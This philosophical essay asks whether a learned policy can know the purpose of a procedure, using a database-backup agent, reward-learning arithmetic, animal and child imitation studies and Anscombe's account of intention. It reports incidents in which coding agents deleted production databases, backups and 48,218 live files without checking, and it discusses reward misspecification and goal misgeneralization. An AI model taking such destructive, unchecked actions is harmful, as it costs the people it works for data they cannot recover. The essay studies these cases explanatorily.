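# Whether a learned policy can know the purpose of the procedure it executes

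## What a policy, a procedure and a purpose are

In machine learning, a policy is a mapping, usually a neural network, from what a system observes to what it does next. A procedure is a repeatable sequence of steps, such as those for checking an invoice or updating a database, that a policy carries out in a particular kind of situation. People who carry out procedures can usually say what purpose the steps serve, and they drop or change a step that no longer serves it. It is less clear whether a learned policy can know the purpose of the procedure it executes, partly because "know the purpose" can mean several different things.

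Suppose a software agent looks after a company's database. Staff ask it to make changes, such as adding a column, merging two tables or deleting last year's records. Before each change, the agent runs a backup tool that copies the data to a separate disk. The purpose of the copy is to let someone restore the data if the change fails. The agent learned this routine in training and has never skipped the backup. Does it know what the backup is for?

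The example is close to current practice. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) lists three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted a production database, the live one that a service depends on. Each time, the data was recovered through a layer that the agent could not reach.

### Policies and how training shapes them

Researchers write a policy as π(a|s), the probability that the system takes action a in state s. For the backup agent, s is whatever it can observe, such as the requested change and the log of recent commands, and a is the next command. Suppose that π(run backup | change requested, no backup yet) = 0.99 and π(make change | change requested, backup finished) = 0.99. These two probabilities describe the procedure almost completely, but neither refers to restoring anything. π also doesn't specify how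 the system computes its probabilities, so a lookup table and a program that searches through possible futures can implement the same π. An agent can respond only to what s contains, so if the log omits the size of the backup file, no policy defined on that log can treat an empty file differently from a full one.

Designers can obtain such a policy by imitation. They collect records of skilled administrators at work, as pairs of a state and the action taken in it, and adjust the network's parameters θ until the recorded actions become probable, usually by minimising the loss −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) over all the pairs. The administrators had reasons for backing up, but the records reflect those reasons only where they affected what someone did. Records of routine backups show only the order of the steps, whereas a record of an administrator stopping at an empty backup file also gives some evidence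 of the purpose. If the records contain no broken backups, a network that would stop at an empty file fits them as well as one that would carry on.

In training by reward, the agent tries actions instead of copying an expert. A program or a person scores the results with a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to high scores more probable. Because an action's benefit may come only later, the agent is usually trained to maximize the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Designers of the backup agent might give +1 whenever a backup precedes a change, or −100 whenever the company loses data for good. The second reward is tied to the purpose, but only in runs where a change fails and someone needs the copy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward misspecified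 to the extent that it fails to correspond to the designer's actual preferences. The +1 reward is misspecified because an agent could collect it by making backups that nobody can open.

### A small network and a language model

What a policy could know depends heavily on what else it has learned. A small network trained only on the backup task may receive a few dozen numbers and choose among a handful of commands. Its inputs never include an explanation of backups, and its training may not have included restoring data from one.

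A language model is trained differently. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on a very large body of text that includes manuals, textbooks and complaints from people who lost their data. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and often train it by reward as well. Such a model could explain what backups are for before it ever ran one.

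General knowledge of this kind can affect what an agent does. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that receive a written operating procedure for a machine as part of their instructions. When the procedure did not cover a situation, the agents usually issued commands based on common sense, though the commands were not always accurate. A small network lacks this general knowledge and may hold no information about the purpose at all. A language model that can explain backups in general may still run this particular backup only because fine-tuning made the command probable. The explanation it can give may therefore play no part in what it does.

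The training method does not settle either doubt. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) allows that an algorithm that only minimises a loss may still produce, as a by-product, internal states that play the role of beliefs. Whether a given system has such states is then largely an empirical question.

### Four places where a purpose can lie

Someone who says the agent knows what the backup is for may be referring to the designer, the training, the agent's behavior or what the agent says.

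The designer's purpose is what the people who built or trained the system want the procedure to achieve. A ten-line script that copies the database every night serves that purpose as well as a learned policy does, but people don't credit the script with knowledge. In this sense of purpose, "it knows what the backup is for" is a loose way of saying that the designers know. A procedure's effect can also differ from its designers' purpose. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally wiped its main database. GitLab recovered the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier to fill a test environment. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), such snapshots were not really meant for disaster recovery.

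A purpose can also lie in the training history, as a selected function, which is the effect that explains why training kept a behaviour. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of the heart, which is there to pump blood in the sense that natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models, where a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts an outcome of behaviour as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the system's disposition to behave that way.

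If training gave the backup agent a reward of +1 per backup and no run ever included a restoration, the appearance of a backup file reinforced the habit. By this criterion, the selected function of the step is therefore to produce files, whatever the designers intended. Having a function also doesn't require knowledge of it, since a heart pumps blood without knowing anything about blood. If this criterion is the only basis for saying that the agent "knows what the backup is for", the claim means only that a certain effect in training explains why the agent makes backups.

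A policy's own aim is the outcome it adjusts its behaviour to achieve when circumstances change. In this sense of purpose, the claim to knowledge begins to concern the agent itself, because an agent that aims to keep data restorable would act differently if the backup stopped achieving that. Ngo and colleagues define a stricter notion, planning towards internally represented goals, which requires a policy to consistently select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent trained by reward may not internalise the reward function as its goal. In goal misgeneralization, a policy in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

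In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness is an objective quantity that can be measured. Researchers look for goals in either behaviour or internal states, and they think both methods show only how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right about goal-directedness in general, but the narrower question of whether the agent stops at an empty backup file does not depend on anyone's model of goals.

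Finally, a system may be able to say what the procedure is for, and its statement can be correct even if it did not guide the system's actions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Kaya and colleagues note that the provider later recovered the data from its own backups. According to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, when the founder asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking whether other environments shared the storage volume or reading the provider's documentation. The agent named sensible precautions that it had not taken. The list is also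 little help in explaining why it acted as it did, because any competent reader of the log could have compiled it afterwards.

When people act with an aim, they can normally say what it is, as part of what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what it is intentionally doing. A small network might have an aim without being able to use language at all, and a language model might describe an aim it doesn't have.

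### Four variations on the backup

With small changes to the example, following the steps no longer serves the purpose. In each variation below, a colleague requests a change as usual, which is the cue to make a backup, but either there is nothing to protect or the backup fails to protect what it should.

| Variation | An agent that knew the purpose | An agent that knew only the steps |
|---|---|---|
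| The data are worthless: a scratch database full of random test values | Makes the change without a backup, at least when a backup costs time or space | Backs up the random values, then makes the change |
| The backup tool writes empty files | Holds the change back and reports the fault, or copies the data some other way | Runs the tool, then makes the change with nothing to restore from |
| A good copy already exists: current, complete and restorable | Relies on that copy and makes the change | Makes another copy, then makes the change |
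| The backup would overwrite the only good copy: the live data are already corrupt and the tool reuses one file name | Writes the new copy elsewhere, or stops and asks | Replaces the good copy with a corrupt one, then makes the change |

Backing up a scratch database is weak evidence that an agent doesn't know the purpose of the procedure, unless the backup uses a lot of resources. An unnecessary backup usually uses few, and an agent that knew the purpose might make one anyway, because judging data worthless is a risk. The empty files and the overwritten copy are stronger tests, because carrying out the steps in those cases leaves the data unprotected or destroys the protection they had.

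Empty backups occur in practice. GitLab's daily backup job used version 9.2 of a tool from the database program PostgreSQL, but the database was on version 9.6. The tool stopped with an error, the receiving mail server rejected the emails reporting it, and when engineers went to fetch the backups, the storage was empty. In its first notes on the incident, GitLab described the job as "producing files only a few bytes in size". Presumably everyone involved knew what backups are for, but nobody regularly tested them and no sign of the failure reached anyone in time. Likewise, an agent that carries on after an empty backup may know what the backup is for and not know that it failed, so a fair test has to put the fault where the agent can observe it.

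A similar caution applies to a case in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. A developer told a coding agent to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent cleared out an old test environment containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. It followed them into the live files and deleted 48,218 of those files. The clean-up defeated the purpose of working on copies, which is to protect the originals. But the agent had apparently failed to recognise the junctions as pointers, and it could have made that mistake about the folders while understanding well why one makes copies.

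Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models a range of database tasks. With out-of-the-box access, their four main models permanently lost protected rows in 392 trials, and in 215 of those the only loss was the backup copy of the orders table. Of the 215, 154 came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. The other 61 came from a request to free disk space immediately. An agent that deletes a backup on request is following an instruction, and an agent short of space that drops a duplicate while the original survives may be doing what a person who understood copies would do. The deletions therefore don't show that the models did not know what a backup is for. The study uses the models as a source of mistakes and does not test what they know.

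### Why a single correct response proves little

A success, like a failure, can have several explanations. Suppose the agent finds an empty backup file and does not make the change. It may be aiming to keep the data restorable. It may have learned an extra step from the administrators' records, which is to stop if the file size is zero. The tool may have printed a warning, and fine-tuning may have taught the agent to stop at any warning. Or, since π gives only probabilities, the agent may stop in three runs out of ten, and this was one of the three. All these policies can produce the same response here, but they differ in other cases, such as a backup file of the right size that contains garbage.

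Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose an agent with the purpose responds correctly with probability 0.95, and an agent without it does so with probability 0.5, through luck or a convenient extra rule. One correct response multiplies the odds that the agent has the purpose by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 66 per cent. Correct responses to all four variations multiply the odds by 1.9⁴, about 13, which raises it to about 93 per cent. The multiplication assumes that the responses are independent given the kind of agent, and a single shortcut can break that assumption. An agent that stops whenever anything looks unusual would pass both the variation with the empty files and the one with the overwritten copy. The other two variations are worth including because the right response to them is to go ahead, so this agent would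 fail them.

One or two good answers are often enough to show that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every likely misunderstanding. In their notation, f* is the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h is the set of interpretations that humans might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is identical to f*. This guarantee covers only members of F_h, so if a language model can misunderstand in ways that no human does, it can answer every question in S correctly and still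 have the concept wrong.

The experiment found many such cases. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to generate or edit an example of it. When classifying examples, the models had an error score of 0.55, where 1 is equivalent to guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the argument about keystones does not depend on them.

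A human administrator who runs daily backups but refuses to overwrite the only good copy almost certainly understands what backups are for, since hardly any human misunderstanding would produce both behaviors. A learned policy might go wrong in more ways, most of them unknown, so the same refusal is much weaker evidence of understanding until the policy also responds correctly in other cases, including ones its training did not cover.

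## How training gives a procedure a purpose the policy need not know

If an agent backs up a database because backups scored well in training, its backup routine has a selected function. Whether the agent learns anything about that function depends on what the reward changes, which a single training step can show.

### What one reward changes

The basic policy-gradient method, a common way of training by reward, uses the update

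θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and R for the reward that followed action a in state s. The baseline b is often the average of recent rewards, and α sets how far one result can move the parameters. Moving θ a small step along the gradient ∇log π(a|s) makes action a more probable in state s. The update moves θ in that direction when the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction when it is below.

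Suppose the backup agent has only two commands, "run backup" and "make change", and keeps an adjustable score for each, θ₁ and θ₂. The probability of running the backup is e^θ₁/(e^θ₁ + e^θ₂). Both scores start at 0, so each command has probability 0.5. The agent happens to run the backup, and the scoring program returns R = 1. Let α = 0.5 and b = 0. For a policy of this form, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the chosen command's score and −0.5 for the other. θ₁ rises to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and θ₂ falls to −0.25, which raises the probability of a backup to about 0.62. A second rewarded backup would raise it to about 0.71.

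When training ends, the engineers keep θ and can switch off the scoring program. The agent chooses its next command by computing probabilities from θ and s, without using R. The parameters don't record how large the reward was, since the same step with R = 101 and b = 100 would have produced the same 0.25.

A policy may have no access to the information used to calculate its reward, even during training. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), one network asks questions about a picture, and a second network, the guesser, uses the answers to pick an object. The questioner receives a reward of 1 if the guesser picks the right object and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on which object is the target, but the questioner's input contains only the picture and the dialogue so far. The method still works because the reward is used only to update the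 questioner's weights.

A 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The second claim is a prediction that the update rule doesn't settle. If a network happened to choose its actions by estimating what the scoring program would reward, it would also earn high rewards, and the update would strengthen that habit like any other. The arithmetic of the update does support the narrower claim in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function.

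### Policies that do consult their reward

Some designers feed each reward back to the network as part of its next input, so the network can adjust within a single task. R is then part of s, and the next command can depend on it. A planning program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through possible moves and favours those that lead towards a win, the same outcome that earned reward in training. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx models an agent that treats rewards as observations about a hidden quantity, its basic value. Such an agent can also revise what it values by inference, like someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

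Language models can take account of how they are scored without receiving a score. Their training data describes software tests, exam rubrics and human raters, and they may infer from a task how someone will grade it. Scores can also shape a system through its instructions while θ stays fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses persistent prompt optimisation, which revises written instructions to raise a score and applies the result to later inputs. One misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers, but people can read the prompt, compare versions and restore an old one. This is much harder when a change is spread over millions of parameters.

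Even an agent that consults its reward may know only how it is scored. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine the designer's ends with means to those ends. The +1 for each backup file rewards a means, and an agent that modeled this reward perfectly would know only that backup files earn points.

### Selected functions and free-floating rationales

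The update rule also helps define a selected function more exactly, as the effect without which the behaviour would not have been reinforced. Running a backup writes a file, adds a line to a log and warms the disk slightly, and all these effects accompany every reward. The habit would have grown just as well on a cooler disk. But if backups had written no file, the scoring program would have returned 0 and the habit would not have grown, so writing the file is the selected function. Identifying it requires facts about the training runs and the scoring program, but none about what the agent can detect or represent.

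The philosopher Daniel Dennett called reasons of this kind free-floating rationales. They are reasons why a behaviour is worth having, and they can exist before anyone has thought of them. One of his examples is a ground-nesting bird that feigns injury when a predator approaches, which draws it away from the chicks. *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015) quotes a passage in which Dennett asks who recognised this rationale if neither the bird nor its ancestors did. He answers that Mother Nature did, meaning natural selection, which has no mind. Birds that happened to perform the display raised more chicks, and a biologist can later work out why.

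Such a bird has what Dennett calls competence without comprehension. *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (Dennett, 2009) starts with a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one need not know how to make a "perfect and beautiful machine" in order to make it. Dennett accepts the description and finds a similar inversion in the work of Alan Turing, who showed that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

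The 2015 post that quotes the passage about the bird argues that free-floating rationales are redundant, because they add nothing and make nothing more predictable once someone has described the pattern of behaviour and its evolutionary history. This is largely right for a finished policy, since anyone who knows π can already predict its next command. The selected function is more useful for predicting what further training will do. If a backup habit grew because files earned points, and the engineers now give points only for files that restore, the habit will come under pressure to change. The agent does not need to have the rationale in mind in either case.

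### The wasp that checks its burrow

For decades, philosophers and cognitive scientists illustrated competence without comprehension with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. The wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, forty times in a row. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour.

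Ruth Millikan, who also uses biological purposes to explain what following a rule is, concluded from it that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity". Peter Carruthers inferred that the wasp has no conception of the overall goal.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original observations and found that they had been mixed from the start.

| Observer | Wasps | Result when the observer kept moving the prey |
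|---|---|---|
| Jean-Henri Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | In some colonies the wasps always repeated the visit, one of them 40 times. In another they soon dragged the cricket straight in |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | She skipped the visit after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp dragged the prey in |
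| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching and four did not finish for other reasons |

The extra visits may not be pointless either. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow and come out facing the prey, so a wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to turn. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and entering again was almost certainly an adaptation to prey getting stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. A wasp that repeats the visit could be dealing with a real risk in the only way she can, much as an administrator might rerun a check after finding that someone had touched the files.

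Keijzer shows that the anecdote can't support a general claim that insects are rigid, but not that the wasps know what their routine is for. A wasp that skips the visit after four repeats may simply have a response that weakens with repetition, which requires no thought about larvae.

Baerends and his future wife obtained better evidence with plaster nests, in which they could change the number of caterpillars. How much food a wasp brought that day, and even the next, depended on the larva's growth and the number of caterpillars left when she inspected the nest in the morning. She was adjusting to something that matters for the purpose, and the famous test of moving the cricket hardly measures that kind of adjustment. The adjustment could still come from a fixed response to a few cues, such as the larva's size. But rigidity in one step of a long routine is weak evidence that whatever performs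 it understands none of the rest.

### People who carry out steps they can't explain

Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid, but let the solids stand for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, but it would leave enough cyanide to do harm over years. A cook who left out the slow steps would notice nothing wrong for a long time. She may know that the whole procedure makes the roots fit to eat without knowing what the two days of waiting contribute.

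Experiments on copying show that people also carry out steps that have no effect. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four. A demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to fetch food or a sticker. There were two boxes, one opaque and one clear. With the clear box, subjects could see that the top hole led nowhere. The researchers measured the share of each subject's tool insertions that went into the top hole.

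| Group | First box (median share) | Second box (median share) |
|---|---|---|
| Six chimpanzees | Opaque: 59% | Clear: 6% |
| Six chimpanzees | Clear: 0% | Opaque: 8% |
| Eight children | Opaque: 71% | Clear: 80% |
| Eight children | Clear: 75% | Opaque: 80% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, and those that started with the clear box mostly still left it out when the box was opaque. The children copied it throughout, although the demonstrator had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. The groups were small, but the difference between the species was large. Other experiments had shown that children of this age can tell which steps matter, so ignorance is not the obvious explanation.

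In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed that children treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works, and so come to believe that the useless steps are necessary. The researchers first trained children to spot unnecessary steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied useless steps on new objects, even when an adult told them to copy only what was necessary.

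The results of *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* fit badly with the idea that children copy unnecessary actions because they mistakenly believe those actions have an effect. With familiar objects, 62 per cent of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and these children afterwards rated it as more irrational than the others did. A mistaken causal belief should have made them rate it as more sensible. They apparently knew the step was silly and copied it anyway, perhaps because doing things the adult's way was a purpose in itself. Social pressure is unlikely to explain every case, though. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and raises the possibility that people assume a copied step is necessary without having any particular purpose for it in mind.

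People drop useless steps only slowly as they gain experience. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, participants performed 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box, 40 per cent on the second and 38 per cent on the third. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that children often choose the most efficient means and leave out superfluous actions, but that at other times children and adults copy bizarre steps so faithfully that they put the goal at risk. A policy that repeats a pointless step could likewise have the information that the step is pointless, but still repeat it because of some other part of its training.

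### A faster wheel without better understanding

The children in these experiments copied a fixed routine, but techniques also improve as people pass them on. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether techniques can improve without people coming to understand them better. Students in France tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their results.

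The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person in the chain to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. Better wheels had spread down the chains because people kept what worked. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was 4.60 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

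In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both relevant factors, the wheel's moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Those who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

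Critics dispute how much the experiment shows about understanding in general. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin objects that imperfect causal understanding is not the same as none, and notes that the students avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* calls the experiment elegant but defends a larger role for reasoning about how tools work. Even the students who inherited no theory answered both kinds of question better than chance, so the results support improvement without *growing* understanding. All the students knew what the wheel was for, since the experimenters had told them to make it fast, but they lacked an account of how the position of each weight served that purpose.

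### From selection to knowledge

If training selected a behaviour for X, does it follow that the policy knows the behaviour is for X? Suppose two companies train copies of the backup agent with the same random numbers. One company's scoring program returns 1 when a backup file appears. The other's restores the file on a spare machine and returns 1 only if the data are intact. If the backup tool never fails during training, both programs return the same number at every step, so the updates produce the same θ at both companies.

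Training selected the first agent for making a file appear and the second for making a copy that restores data. Yet their networks are identical, and both agents will do the same thing when they find an empty file and give the same explanation if asked. If the second agent knows that backups are for restoring data, the first has as good a claim to know it, although its training never selected for restoration. So selection for an effect is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing about it.

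A difference only in the two agents' pasts would not affect any command they issue, or help anyone decide which of them to trust with a corrupt database. This is true even if, as some philosophers hold, an internal state's history helps determine what it represents, so that identical networks with different pasts can represent different things.

Training can still favour a policy that is sensitive to the purpose if that sensitivity changes the reward. Suppose one backup in ten is empty, and the scoring program rewards only copies that restore. An agent that never looks at the file averages a reward of 0.9, while one that checks and tries again when necessary can average close to 1, so training updates can reinforce checking. If only one backup in 100,000 is empty, the advantage shrinks to 0.00001 and will probably be lost in the randomness of training, even though the scoring program rewards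 exactly what the designers want. An agent that does learn to check may learn only to look at the file's size if every failed backup in training was empty.

### Understanding a behaviour that selection produced

A policy could understand a behaviour even if blind selection produced it. Dennett advised against crediting an animal with comprehension when its competence can be explained without it. That is a sensible rule about evidence, but it does not show that comprehension is impossible. In remarks published by Big Think, he said that comprehension results from many competences, although people usually think it produces them. Natural selection produced the human brain, and people understand things, so such an origin does not rule out understanding.

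Learning what a procedure is for does not change how it originated. A manioc cook who studies chemistry can find out what the two days of waiting contribute, though her community used the technique for generations without knowing this. She may keep following the same steps, but she can now skip the wait for a variety with little cyanide, or try a quicker method and test the result for cyanide before serving it. The chimpanzees that met the clear box first did something similar on a smaller scale, since what they had seen in it still guided them when they could no longer see inside. Horner and Whiten caution that a simple rule, that the tool must touch the reward, would be enough to explain this.

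A language model's explanation of backups, which it learned from text, can become linked to the habit it learned from reward training. If the model earns more reward by using the explanation to check whether a backup can be restored than by only running the tool, the training update can make it more likely to use the explanation that way.

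## Knowing what one is doing and why: Anscombe's practical knowledge

A language model that uses its explanation of backups when it makes a backup seems to know more than a model that can only recite the explanation. People can also know a procedure's purpose in different ways, and philosophers have long argued about how those ways are related.

### Facts, skill and practical knowledge

An agent can know from a book that backups let people restore lost data, without ever having touched a database. It can also know how to make a backup, which it shows by making usable ones in varied conditions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that such skill does not consist in knowing facts. If acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, consulting that fact intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in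 2001 that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. In their view, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim, and grasps it as something to do, not only as a description. On either view, someone can know how to run a backup without knowing what backups are for, and the reverse is also possible.

Practical knowledge concerns what one is intentionally doing. Schwenkler's *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* describes it as the way a person knows, from her own point of view, what is happening when she exercises a skill, rather than simply a kind of know-how. An administrator who means to list the files in a folder might type the backup command out of habit. She knows what backups are for and how to make them, but she does not know that she is making one.

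### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from requests for evidence and for causes. Suppose someone remarks that the agent backed up the orders table, and a colleague asks why. "The log shows it" gives evidence that the remark is true. "Fine-tuning made that command probable" gives a cause. "To get the orders back if the merge fails" gives a reason for acting, which is the kind of answer Anscombe has in mind.

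A person can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I didn't know I was doing that". Any action has many true descriptions, and the person may know it under only some of them. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables on a board without noticing the soap on it. The cook is intentionally making a salad, but is not intentionally putting soap in it. Likewise, the coding agent that followed folder pointers into a developer's live files apparently did not know that it was deleting them. If the question "Why?" applies to that agent at all, it applies to clearing out the old test environment, not to deleting the live files.

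Anscombe also excludes some involuntary movements from intentional action, such as the jerk of a muscle as one falls asleep. The person knows about the jerk without looking, but does not know its cause in the same way. "For no particular reason" is sometimes a truthful answer to the question "Why?", and giving it does not reject the question. But Anscombe argues that if nobody ever had any other answer, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

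Speaks doubts that these conditions define intentional action. A dizzy person may know directly that she is falling because she is dizzy, yet she does not fall intentionally. People who deceive themselves about their motives act intentionally but give the wrong reason. A policy's false answer to "Why?" therefore does not prove that it acted without an aim.

### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump that fills the water supply of a house. Someone has poisoned the water. The man knows this and wants the people inside dead, because they belong to a government he hopes to bring down. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. He can explain the pumping by saying that he is filling the supply, and explain that by saying that he is poisoning the people in the house. For Anscombe, this is one action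 with several descriptions, each giving the means to the next. The last gives the intention with which he does everything before it.

Millgram says that an agent needs only a working sense of what leads to what, not a detailed theory of how each step brings about the next. But Anscombe holds that an agent that does one thing in order that another should happen must treat "but if you do that, the other thing won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. A man can't be going upstairs to fetch his camera if he knows that the camera is in the basement. Likewise, an agent that knows the backup tool writes only empty files cannot be running it in order to make the change reversible.

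A person can keep an intention when the means they chose is blocked. Millgram points out that if the pipe has a hole in it, the man can plug the hole or carry the water up in a bucket. Similarly, an agent that intends to make a change reversible can copy the data with another tool when the usual one fails.

The man's own account of his intention doesn't settle what it is. Anscombe considers a version in which he knows about the poison but claims he was only doing his job. According to Millgram, she thinks it absurd that he could answer a charge of murder by saying he had only meant to earn his pay. His other behaviour could count against him, for instance if he kept pumping after his employer told him to go home.

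### Knowing without looking

A person who types with her eyes shut can say what she is writing without reading it. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation. A simpler example is knowing the position of your limbs, which *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein. People normally know that a knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in it. Anscombe extends the idea to intentional action. A man pumping water knows without observation that he is filling the supply, and not only that his arm is moving.

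This seems to claim too much, since a leak could keep the water from reaching the house. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, calls Donald Davidson's version of the objection the most influential criticism of Anscombe's thesis. Davidson imagined a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be intentionally making all ten without knowing whether the writing is reaching the last sheet.

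The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out several replies. One is that the man intends only to try to make ten copies. Another relies on the difference between "he is making" and "he has made". Someone who is crossing a road may never reach the other side, and similarly the man can know that he is making ten copies even if he is unsure that they are all going through the first time. A backup agent is often in his position. It cannot be sure that a copy will restore until it tries, so it would be unfair to require it to know the result in advance. But if the agent is making a restorable copy intentionally, a bad file should normally lead it to try again or stop.

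Anscombe also discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what people are doing on the site because he gave the orders, and she asks how this can be knowledge if nobody carries out the orders. A software agent resembles him, since it issues commands for other programs to execute and has access only to what they send back.

### The shopper, the detective and the cause of an action

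Anscombe uses an example of two lists to distinguish practical knowledge from speculative knowledge, which has to fit facts that are already there. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he has put margarine in his basket, his mistake lies in what he did, and he can correct it by fetching butter. If the detective has written "butter" when the man took margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should change the word.

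An agent's log is like the detective's list. An agent that reads its log and reports that it made a backup knows this only as any other reader could. A plan written beforehand is more like the shopper's list, as long as the agent corrects its actions when they depart from the plan.

Anscombe takes from Thomas Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Many commentators think she means a formal cause, Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. An efficient cause, by contrast, brings something about, as an axe brings down a tree. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti moves her hand to crack an egg for the soufflé she is making for her daughter's breakfast. Her hand could move the same way if she only wanted to see whether the egg was fresh. Her understanding of what she is doing makes the movement part of preparing breakfast. Schwenkler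 argues that this account is incomplete without an explanation of how such knowledge affects the movements themselves.

### Purpose and point

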